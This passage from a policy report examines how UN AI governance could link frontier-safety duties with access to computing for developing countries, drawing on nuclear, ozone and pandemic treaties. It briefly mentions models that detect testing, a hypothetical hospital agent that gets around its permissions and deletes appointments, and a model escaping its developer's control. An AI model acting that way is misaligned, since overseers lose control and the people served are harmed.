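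That is a good rule, but it can't show how far members' employers and governments influence their judgement. Ressa acknowledged that people from industry sit on the Panel. Song Haitao, a Chinese member who presented the findings on governance, cited China's work with the UN as an example of helping developing countries. An American official who already distrusts the Panel would hardly find that remark reassuring, though it may well be accurate. The consensus requirement offers some protection because one member cannot insert a claim that the other 39 reject, but it also lets a determined member keep out an unwelcome finding.

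The EU supports the Panel but also sought to protect its independence. The EU's statement in Geneva, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called it critical that the Panel work "free of any external pressure or influence".

### What governments said in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. At the close, a co-chair gave a figure of more than 4,200, but that was the number of people who had registered.

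Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke on the second day, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, another automatic transcript. The "absence of the United States" that Aneja and Gupta describe is therefore true only of senior politicians. Strickland described voluntary cooperation between government and industry as the only approach to AI security "agile enough to meet challenges as they arise".

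The table compares the main statements. Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends, a set of countries that support international cooperation on AI capacity-building.

| Speaker | On safety | On sharing AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary cooperation with companies | Spread the full range of American AI technology to partner countries |
| China | A balance between development and safety, with ethics reviews of technology | Open-source models and practical help for the Global South |
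| EU | Risk-based rules, independent evidence and timely information-sharing | Widely accessible AI; an offer to share its experience of regulation |
| G77 and China | Responsible governance that all countries help to shape | Permanent capacity-building, technology transfer and finance |
| Group of Friends | Shared risk-assessment tools and safety-testing data | Data centres, networks, skills and technology |

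Developing countries mostly put capacity first in their speeches. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". Pakistan's minister said that "inclusion without investment is an empty promise". But several governments also wanted strong safety measures. Eswatini's prime minister said voluntary principles were not enough and asked for enforceable, auditable rules. Cambodia wanted countries to cooperate on monitoring incidents so they could learn from one another's failures. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work on a possible global treaty on AI risks.

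The Group of Friends made the most interesting request because it treated safety information as one of the benefits to share. If Zambian officials could see how a model had performed in British or American tests, they would not need to build their own testing institute before deciding whether to use the model in a hospital. The testers would have to share summaries because full results are sensitive. The group's statement also urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law. The United States would probably take this as an attack on its sanctions and export controls, which may make it harder to win American support for sharing safety information.

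### Whether the Dialogue joined the agendas

The Dialogue had four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Delegates discussed divides on Monday afternoon and safety on Tuesday morning. The session on divides ran at the same time as the one on opportunities, so a delegation with one AI expert had to choose between two subjects that matter a great deal to developing countries.

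The UN paired safety with the compatibility of different countries' rules, which makes sense for a company that sells in 40 markets. A government without a testing team would have found it more useful to discuss safety alongside capacity. Urvashi Aneja connected the two anyway. She described countries' weak capacity for oversight as an AI divide that people rarely discuss, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade.

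In their summary, the co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network sets out:

1. AI holds great promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Lasting gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine who benefits, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
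4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

Safe AI was one of the four themes, but frontier safety doesn't have its own area, as AI divides do. None of the areas mentions testing advanced models, loss of control or incident reporting. Children's safety features much more prominently, probably because nearly every government wants to be seen protecting children. The co-chairs were describing what delegates had agreed on, so the omission of frontier safety may reflect disagreement about frontier models more than a lack of interest.

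The four areas do not include two requests that five civil-society coalitions made to the co-chairs in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The coalitions asked for a precautionary approach to developing and using AI, and for clear bans or moratoriums, including on AI that meaningfully adds to the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

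The first area comes closest to joining the two agendas, since it makes AI's promise depend on both managing risks and building capacity. But it is a general observation that does not require a frontier state to supply anything or a recipient to adopt any safety measure. The American resolution of 2024 has a similar passage, in which governments agree that safety standards should not hinder access. If a standard did hinder access, a developing country could cite the passage but would have no right to compensation or an exemption.

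Indonesia's minister made the clearest link between the two agendas with the phrase "capacity before compliance". A generous reading is that Indonesia will accept common rules once it has the skills and computing power to follow them, and that other countries could speed this up with funding. A sceptic in Washington or Brussels might see it as a reason to put off safety duties indefinitely. The minister asked for access to computing, technology partnerships and voluntary finance. Other countries would have an offer to negotiate over if they knew how much capacity would be enough and which duties would follow, but the minister specified neither.

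The UN has put both agendas before the same people, with the same evidence. Neither the summits nor the small groups have managed that since 2024, and it may make a bargain easier later. But in Geneva, no government had to concede anything on one agenda to gain something on the other.

### Who would pay for capacity

Guterres has asked for a Global Fund for AI to build skills, data and affordable computing power. In New Delhi in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion. In Geneva he called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" compared with private investment in AI infrastructure, which had approached half a trillion dollars the year before. His target would be about 0.6% of that investment.

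The fund is one of four linked proposals. Senegal's minister listed the others as a platform where donors coordinate, a way to contribute in kind, and a network of training and research centres. Contributions in kind could matter a lot, because a company may find it easier to donate idle computing time than cash. But a company could also donate time on its own system to win a long-term customer, so recipients would need some choice over what they accept.

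Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the fund in Geneva, but the American, Chinese and EU speakers pledged nothing to it. Guterres said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations, so the fund was still a proposal nearly two years after the Compact, whereas the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue had taken eleven months.

The network has moved faster, perhaps because it requires less of governments. More than 20 countries, including China, India, Germany, Japan and Kenya, have nominated centres and agreed on a framework for sharing expertise, computing and data. One of the network's facilitators, from a digital university in Senegal, argued that money alone could not build capacity and that countries also needed lasting partnerships between institutions. That is true, but the centres still need money for basic running costs such as electricity.

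UN agencies already do a good deal of this work, mostly separately. A UNESCO official told the Dialogue that a survey had found 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body. The agencies had produced many tools and much research but comparatively little training. A new online hub lists their courses and fellowships, which should help ministries find them, but it does not add any places.

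The AI for Good Global Commission, a separate body, brings in people who could provide funding. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, launched it on July 2 with the heads of Salesforce and the ITU. Its about 44 members include several heads of state and senior executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. They first met on July 8, the day after the Dialogue ended, and made helping the 2.2 billion people who are still offline their priority.

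Internet access is a sound place to start, but it's also the part of the cooperation agenda that requires AI companies to give up the least control. Nvidia's chief executive can support a broadband project without discussing who gets scarce chips. The commission might become a useful source of money and equipment. For now it has influential members and a priority, but no power to bind those members to either agenda.

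### The next session in New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. The UN has announced that the new co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Between them, they have reasons to care about both agendas. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, where ministers addressed severe risks and the AI divide in one statement, and Saint Kitts and Nevis is a small island state that depends on AI from abroad.

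They will have more evidence to work with. The Panel is due to publish its next annual report before the session, and it also plans shorter briefs on child safety, the environment and how well different rules work. The work on rules could be especially useful, because governments that disagree about a rule in principle may still accept data on its effects.

The political conditions are less promising. Guterres, the fund's most prominent advocate, leaves office at the end of 2026. The resolution set up the Dialogue as a yearly event, but participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise understood its mandate to cover only one more meeting. The Panel has a three-year term. Governments are due to review the Global Digital Compact around the time of the New York session, and could then extend the Dialogue, change it or let it lapse.

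At the end of the Geneva meeting, a co-chair passed on a challenge to return with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". Examples would be a pledge of money to the fund, or a promise by a safety institute to share test summaries with countries that have no such institute. A government would have to volunteer either one, because resolution 79/325 does not require governments to bring commitments to New York.

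## How earlier treaties exchanged restraint for access

No government in Geneva made a concession on safety in return for one on access, or the reverse. Joining two negotiations to make such trades possible is called issue linkage. Governments have tried it in at least three treaties, covering nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and pandemics, with very different results.

### A worked example

Suppose a frontier state and a partner country without frontier developers are considering two deals. Under the safety deal, both accept testing and incident reporting. Under the access deal, the frontier state supplies the partner with computing power and training. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A positive number means a country is better off than with no deal.

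| | Safety deal alone | Access deal alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier state | +6 | -3 | +3 |
| Partner country | -1 | +5 | +4 |

Both states gain from a package that combines safety and access, even though the partner refuses the safety deal alone and the frontier state refuses the access deal alone. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, derived this idea from the economics of exchange. They noted that most well-known linkages of their time looked more like strong countries using their power in one field to get their way in another than like mutually beneficial trades.

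If the frontier state could get +5 from a safety deal with its rival alone, it would choose that over the package's +3, and the partner would lose its +4. Talks like those between Washington and Beijing might one day produce such a deal. Bringing the partner in afterwards would raise the frontier state's safety gain by only 1, from 5 to 6, while giving the partner access would still reduce the frontier state's payoff by 3.

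An exchange could still work if it required less of the frontier state. Before the small deal, the frontier state would have given up as much as 6 for the partner's agreement, and now it will give up at most 1. If it offered training places and summaries of test results, it would lose 0.5 by doing so and the partner would gain 2 from them, leaving the frontier state with 5.5 and the partner with 1 overall.

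One possible remedy is a rule against single-issue deals. Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, call this a "tie-in" and model it for trade and pollution. In the example above, it would leave the frontier state to choose between +3 and nothing. But Conconi and Perroni found that a tie-in can break up an agreement that would otherwise have held, especially if compliance is expensive and countries outside a partial agreement gain little from it. A single country may then prefer to stay out of everything.

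Countries also have to adopt the rule. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2003) examines when countries would vote, before starting two negotiations, to link them. The frontier state in the example would vote against linking them as soon as its rival was willing to talk.

Even a package that both sides want can fail if they don't trust each other to deliver. For example, a country can pass a testing law this year and then wait five years for the promised data centre. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) studies American farm-trade negotiations with Japan and the EU, and argues that institutions make linkage between issues more credible. The three treaties relied on different institutions to do this.

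### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: inspection

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

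The inspections work much like an audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They compare their measurements with the government's records. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

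Money was a small part of the exchange. The IAEA pays for technical help, such as radiotherapy and crop research, largely from a voluntary fund, for which it sought around €90 million a year in the early 2020s. Countries that wanted power reactors had to buy them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them permission to buy, and suppliers later made that permission more valuable by refusing most nuclear trade with countries that did not accept full inspection.

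Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American officials feared in the 1960s. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a central role, but it was not the only cause. West Germany and Japan, for example, also had American military protection, which was probably worth more to them than help with reactors.

The nuclear bargain has also had serious failures, though. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up a voluntary additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India never joined, but in 2008, at American urging, the supplier countries exempted it from their export ban,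 which gave it access to nuclear trade without the restraint that treaty members had accepted.

Progress on disarmament has been worse still. In May 2026 the members' review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row, which its president called "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the immediate failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers' reluctance to talk seriously about disarmament.

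Iran may now leave the treaty. The United States and Israel attacked the country in 2026, and on September 9 the IAEA voted to refer Iran's alleged violations to the UN Security Council, Xinhua reported. In November Iran told the agency that monitoring talks could not proceed under the threat of further attacks, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume inspections once conditions allowed, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). By November 23 bills to leave the treaty were before Iran's parliament, the Russian magazine Profile reported.

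Inspection therefore made only the recipients' side of the exchange credible, because suppliers could confirm that a reactor's fuel was still where it should be. It could not make the nuclear powers disarm, and it does not protect a member from attack.

### The Montreal Protocol: money, trade measures and substitutes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries used most of these chemicals at the time, but China and India planned to build refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people, and using CFCs in them could have undone the rich countries' cuts.

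Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main CFCs per person got ten extra years to meet the Montreal Protocol's limits. That was not enough to bring in China and India. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, and both countries joined the protocol within about two years.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, and would have spent $500,000 on replacements anyway, the fund can cover the other $1.5 million. Donors agree on a new budget every three years, most recently $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and have paid most of what they promised.

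Two details made the promise of money believable. Developing and developed countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the fund, and a contested decision needs a majority on both sides. The 1990 text also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on receiving the money and technology, so they would have a good excuse to stop complying if donors stopped paying.

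A country outside the protocol also risked losing both its suppliers and its customers, because members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Vaaßen, in a student review of the research, describes a similar device called participation linkage, in which one agreement contains sanctions for refusing to join another.

The protocol also benefited from luck in what it regulated. A few large companies made most CFCs, and several of them could expect to sell the replacements. Some electronics manufacturers found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Giving up CFCs cost less than governments had feared, which made the fund affordable.

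Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out nearly all of the CFCs and related chemicals they used. But Russia missed its 1996 deadline, and donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Nobody had declared the illegal production, but the gas was detected in air samples taken thousands of kilometres away.

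### The WHO Pandemic Agreement: an exchange that has not begun

During the Covid-19 pandemic, wealthy countries bought up vaccines while poorer ones waited, and developing countries were still angry about it when the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. Developing countries had some leverage, because vaccine makers need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus from wherever it appears. Indonesia had used this leverage in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu samples in protest at the price of the resulting vaccines.

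The agreement's text, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces, puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". The exchange is supposed to work in four steps:

1. A country that detects a pathogen with pandemic potential quickly shares samples and genetic sequences.
2. Manufacturers that take part sign legally binding contracts with the WHO.
3. In a pandemic emergency, each of them makes available a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. It donates at least 10% and reserves the rest for the WHO at affordable prices.
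4. The WHO's system distributes these products according to health risk and need.

So a company making 50 million doses a month would aim to set aside 10 million, at least 5 million of them free. The text also requires all parts of the system to start together, so that poorer countries don't hand over viruses years before any company owes them a vaccine.

None of this is in operation. Governments left the details to an annex, and the agreement opens for signature only after the World Health Assembly adopts that annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. On May 22, 2026, the Assembly gave negotiators another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Nine rounds since July 2025 have ended without a deal, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress after the latest one in November (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte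 bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*). More rounds will follow in January, February and March, and governments aim to finish by the May 2027 Assembly.

The main dispute is about when companies must accept binding duties. Under the Africa Group's proposal, countries keep control of samples and raw data, and users accept these duties before they get access. The EU wants more flexible access, built on existing laboratories and databases. Buder reports that the EU and other industrialised countries fear that strict contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow the work and drive companies to bypass the system.

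Bypassing it may be easy, because a genetic sequence is information that somebody may already have posted online. Pakistan's delegate answered this point in November: "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). At the same meeting, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience".

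Even a finished annex would have gaps. The United States took no part in the final negotiations on the agreement, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, and it is home to several of the largest vaccine makers. The agreement's future compliance body must be "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations. Delivery of promised doses would therefore depend largely on the contracts and on whether governments allow exports in an emergency.

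### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The table sets the conditions behind the three treaties against those for AI. The entries for AI are a judgement about the present situation.

| | NPT | Montreal Protocol | Pandemic Agreement | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can measure | Uranium and plutonium | Gases in the air | Use of samples and sequences, if the annex allows tracing | Large groups of chips, but hardly copies of a model |
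| Who holds the technology | Mostly states and regulated companies | Chemical companies | Drug companies | AI companies |
| Cost of staying out | Little nuclear trade | No trade in controlled chemicals | Not settled | None in the UN process |
| Money for poorer countries | Voluntary fund | Regular budgets that donors mostly pay | Not settled | A proposed fund without pledges from the main powers |

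The most basic difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves the store 8 kilograms short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts files finds nothing missing. Copying also makes access harder to withdraw. A supplier can stop delivering reactor fuel to a country that breaks its promises, but it can't take back an open-weight model.

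Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025) reject the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb, and that rules for particular uses would be more practical. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, partly because nuclear safeguards rely on physical materials that inspectors can trace and measure.

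These objections are strong for AI in general but weaker for training frontier models. Training one takes many thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count those chips. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, since the same kind of plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But counting chips would not show what a company was training, and would be little help in monitoring a finished model running on a few rented servers. Testing the model is less reliable than weighing plutonium, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

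Private ownership makes a government's promise of access harder to believe. The US government can promise Kenya computing time, but Microsoft or Amazon owns the machines. The pandemic negotiators are trying to solve this with contracts between companies and the WHO, and their slow progress suggests that similar agreements for AI could also take a long time. Governments could instead buy the computing time themselves, which is simpler, but they have not yet offered the money.

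The speed of AI development is a further difficulty. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little since 1970, but a limit on computing power can go out of date as developers get more out of each chip. The Montreal Protocol offers a useful precedent. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them without another round of ratification. But a frontier state would probably be reluctant to let other countries outvote it on AI.

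The largest difference may be in what poorer countries have to offer. West Germany and Sweden could have built nuclear weapons, China and India could have filled millions of refrigerators with CFCs, and Indonesia could withhold its virus samples. Richer countries provided or promised benefits in return because they needed those countries' restraint or help. A country like Paraguay, which trains no frontier models, cannot offer to stop. Some countries have more to bargain with. Malaysia has sites for data centres, Kazakhstan has minerals, and many countries could refuse to host a developer trying to escape rules elsewhere. For now, though, most of the restraint that the safety agenda calls for has to come from the United States, China and their companies.

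The frontier state might prefer the package again if dangerous abilities spread. In the worked example, it abandoned the package because a deal with its rival was worth +5. If developers in 20 countries could build equally dangerous models, a deal between two of those countries might be worth only +2, and the package, at +3, would be the better choice. By then, however, the frontier states would be asking for restraint from countries that already had the technology, and the NPT has done worst with such countries.

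## Whether one framework could hold both agendas

Governments that want to exchange safety commitments for access to AI could build one framework for both agendas or connect existing bodies. Researchers were debating that choice before ChatGPT brought most governments into AI diplomacy.

### The case for one body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in trade, environmental and security agreements. They call governance centralised when one international body has authority over an issue, and fragmented when several bodies with different members and rules share that authority. Trade is largely centralised because of the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is largely fragmented, with hundreds of agreements that sometimes overlap.

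A single body would reduce the workload most for small states. Every forum needs a delegation, a briefing and a report home, and a ministry with one AI official can't cover them all. In 2027 that official will have the UN Dialogue in New York at the start of May and the Geneva summit seven weeks later, plus the talks on autonomous weapons and perhaps WAICO meetings.

One body would also make it harder for countries to forum shop, or take an issue to whichever body is likely to give the answer they want. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries resisted attempts by the UN trade agency UNCTAD to deal with intellectual property, and pushed the subject to another UN agency and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. With AI, the United States can discuss chips in Pax Silica and testing in the safety institutes' network, and most developing countries belong to neither.

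Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and its members took decades to correct this. Similarly, a development bank could fund a health chatbot across a region while a safety institute elsewhere had test results showing that the chatbot's safeguards fail in the local language.

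### The case for several linked bodies

Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach 38%. A negotiation of that length that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT would end in mid-2030.

A body that includes nearly everyone also tends to require little of its members. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. And if a central body fails, or the companies it regulates gain control of it, no other body is ready to take over. Dividing the work among several bodies doesn't fully prevent such control, though, because powerful companies and states can afford to send people to every forum and small ones can't.

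Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They suggested monitoring whether the existing bodies contradicted each other, worked together and filled gaps. Nearly seven years later, outright contradictions are rare, mainly because so few international AI texts are binding. Some bodies do work together, as when the OECD took on the reporting under the G7's code of conduct. But no other group of governments filled the gap left when ministers promised risk thresholds in Seoul and dropped them in Paris, which is a good argument for making somebody responsible.

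Most later research favours linking the existing bodies. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue that a central regulator is unviable in practice because it would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. They find some encouragement in climate policy, where governments turned to action at many levels after failing to reach a central agreement in 2009, but accept that states compete harder over AI.

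Turobov is more optimistic in *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026). His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found similar priorities in all of them, including accountability for automated decisions, help for workers, data protection, and uses in health and climate policy. He concludes that countries can cooperate without identical rules, as long as their different methods protect people equally well. Such cooperation is useful for a company that has to satisfy several regulators. But listing a priority commits a government to very little, and the shared priorities he lists include neither tests of frontier models nor money for computing power.

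In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared 15 AI agreements and institutions and found more division. Bodies that admit members based on shared values tended to emphasise rights and safety, while bodies open to all were more willing to emphasise sovereignty and development. The researchers scored each body by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The safety institutes' network scored -1, the UN process 0 and WAICO, which was still a proposal, +2.

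The scoring method exaggerates the conflict, because a body that strongly supports both agendas can get the same score as one that supports neither. The UN process scored zero even though it got full marks for attention to the global divide. So the scores show that governments have built separate bodies, but they don't rule out one body doing both jobs.

A single authority for all of AI therefore looks unlikely to succeed at present. A narrower arrangement that ties one safety duty to one benefit is easier to defend, whichever bodies run it.

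### A test case

Suppose Paraguay, which has no frontier developer, wants steady use of 500 advanced chips. Its engineers would use them to adapt open-weight models to Guaraní, which most Paraguayans speak, and to run AI systems for public hospitals. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the chips would cost about $11 million a year. In return, Paraguay promises to report serious AI incidents within three days.

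A year later, an AI agent in a hospital in Asunción gets around its permissions and deletes thousands of appointments. Hospitals in 40 other countries use the same model, so a quick report could prevent a lot of harm elsewhere. A good arrangement would supply the chips, get the incident reported, and warn the other countries.

### A framework agreement with annexes

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, have a detailed plan for putting both agendas in one document. They work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation and want the UN Dialogue to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap. Its six annexes would come in pairs:

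- On risks, a framework for evaluating frontier models and a declaration on protecting public information from AI-made falsehoods.
- On rewards, a framework for access to computing power, data and skills, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI.
- On rules, a mechanism for making national regulations compatible and a paper on how the various AI bodies should fit together.

Every UN member could take part in the plan. Frontier developers would disclose more about their models, and countries would accept a common minimum of documentation. Poorer countries would gain regional computing hubs, shared computing time and datasets in many languages. A voluntary trust fund or a system of credits would pay for this. The plan includes a small secretariat but no inspectors. The annexes would begin as "frameworks rather than binding obligations", which is hard to reconcile with the hope that the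 declaration on information will create "enforceable expectations" for online platforms.

Paraguay would seek its computing time from a regional hub. Its incident reports would fit best under the annex on frontier models, which is supposed to set thresholds for disclosure. The two promises would be in the same document, but neither would depend on the other. Paraguay would still be expected to report if donors left the trust fund empty, and it would keep its computing time even if it hid the hospital incident.

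Drafters could fix this with two sentences. One would open the hubs to countries that have a working office for incident reports, and the other would start the duty to report on the day the computing time becomes available. Getting governments to agree would be much harder, because the first is a condition on aid and the second gives donors a deadline.

The timetable is also tight. Camelli and de Mooij allow six months for consultation, a year to work out the content and six months to produce a negotiated text. But the General Assembly would probably have to change the Dialogue's mandate before anyone could negotiate there. The co-chairs did not include the Roadmap among the areas of convergence they identified in July 2026.

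### Access in return for safety standards

A group of suppliers could offer access only to countries that meet safety standards. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) took his model from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which set out how the United States would promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead in AI in a similar way. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use controls on chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the group.

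A supplier could share resources, access or profits, the three options that Clare, Manning and Dennis describe in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. For Paraguay, these might mean chips installed in Asunción, an account at a data centre abroad, or money. The choice affects how well the supplier can enforce the deal. The supplier can suspend an account in minutes, but it can hardly take back 500 chips or money that Paraguay has already spent. An account therefore gives the supplier the most leverage, so Paraguay might prefer the chips.

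Compliance is easier to check here than under the Roadmap because the company running the data centre keeps its own records of faults and unusual activity. If Paraguay hid the hospital incident, the supplier might find out and suspend the account. Suppliers' governments could pay for the computing time, or Paraguay could buy it at a discount.

A careless contract could discourage reporting, though. If officials in Asunción think they will lose access after a bad incident, they have a strong reason to keep quiet. The contract should therefore penalise only the failure to report an incident. It should also require the supplier to tell Paraguay within three days if it sees the same fault elsewhere, such as in a hospital in Ohio.

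The United States has tried a loosely similar design. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 divided the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies faced almost no limits on buying chips, and countries under arms embargoes faced the strictest limits. Paraguay was among the many countries in between, where buyers could get more chips by meeting American security requirements. Those requirements were meant to protect the technology and would not have produced a report on the hospital. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before anyone could see how well the conditions worked.

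### A coordinated network of existing bodies

Kerry and colleagues would keep today's bodies and connect them better. They compare the result to the internet, which works without a central governing body. They also think some duplication is useful, because trying several approaches to the same problem can show which works best. Brookings discloses that Meta and Microsoft are among its donors, and both companies would probably find a loose network less intrusive than a central inspectorate. That is a reason to read the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

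Governments would join whichever parts of the framework suited them. Safety institutes would compare tests, the OECD would collect incident reports, and standards bodies would write technical rules. Development banks, aid agencies and companies would fund access to AI. Each body would check its members in its own way, mostly through peer pressure.

The incident-reporting part is fairly advanced. At a New Delhi session summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to build now. He thought a common reporting framework could grow into an international response centre. At the same session, World Bank vice-president Sangbu Kim wanted developing countries to build safety into AI systems from the design stage,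 with help from richer economies and technology companies.

Those two ideas would fit Paraguay's case well. A development bank could lend money for the computing time and include a grant for a small incident office. The loan agreement would require the office to report in the OECD's format, and the OECD would warn the other 40 countries. None of this needs a new treaty. At the same session, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them, which is a good reason to fund the office.

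The network has weaknesses too. Paraguay would have to repay the loan. It would also report to the OECD, where it has no vote because it is not a member. To address this, Roberts and colleagues suggest that the more representative G20 could ask the OECD to do specific jobs. Nobody in the network could make the developer repair the faulty agent. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) supports the networked approach, but warns that countries skilled at getting others to recognise their rules could gain disproportionate influence.

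### A US-China agreement opened to others later

The United States and China could agree on a short list of safety measures, then invite other countries to join. Kerry and colleagues recommend roughly this order for military AI, because a broad agreement is impossible unless those two accept it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 began with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and other countries joined later. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* adds that the Cold War powers signed arms control agreements while competing to sell nuclear power to developing countries. Rivalry between Pax Silica and WAICO therefore need not rule out a deal on safety.

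A minimum agreement might include a working version of the incident channel that the two governments announced in September, shared tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, and a promise to tell each other if a model escapes its developer's control. Each government would check its own companies and exchange summaries with the other. This would cost little, since both already pay people to test models.

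Paraguay would get very little at first. It could report the hospital incident to the model's American developer, which might tell the US government, which might then tell China's. But deleted appointments in Asunción would probably fall below a threshold meant for incidents that could cause a conflict between great powers. When the agreement opened to other countries, Paraguay would be joining on terms it had not helped to write, and those terms would not include computing power. By then the two powers would also have less reason to offer Paraguay anything in return for signing.

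They could avoid this by writing the terms for later members at the start. For example, any country that set up an incident office could receive warnings immediately and a fixed amount of computing time after reporting for a year. China might like such a clause because it would support its claim to speak for the Global South. The United States could supply the computing time through its own companies, but neither country has proposed such a clause.

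### American opposition

Washington's rejection of global AI governance is most damaging to the Roadmap, which would give the UN a larger role. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home. Camelli and de Mooij answer such concerns by proposing to leave national rules in place and only make them compatible. They also point out that companies pay more to comply when every country's rules differ.

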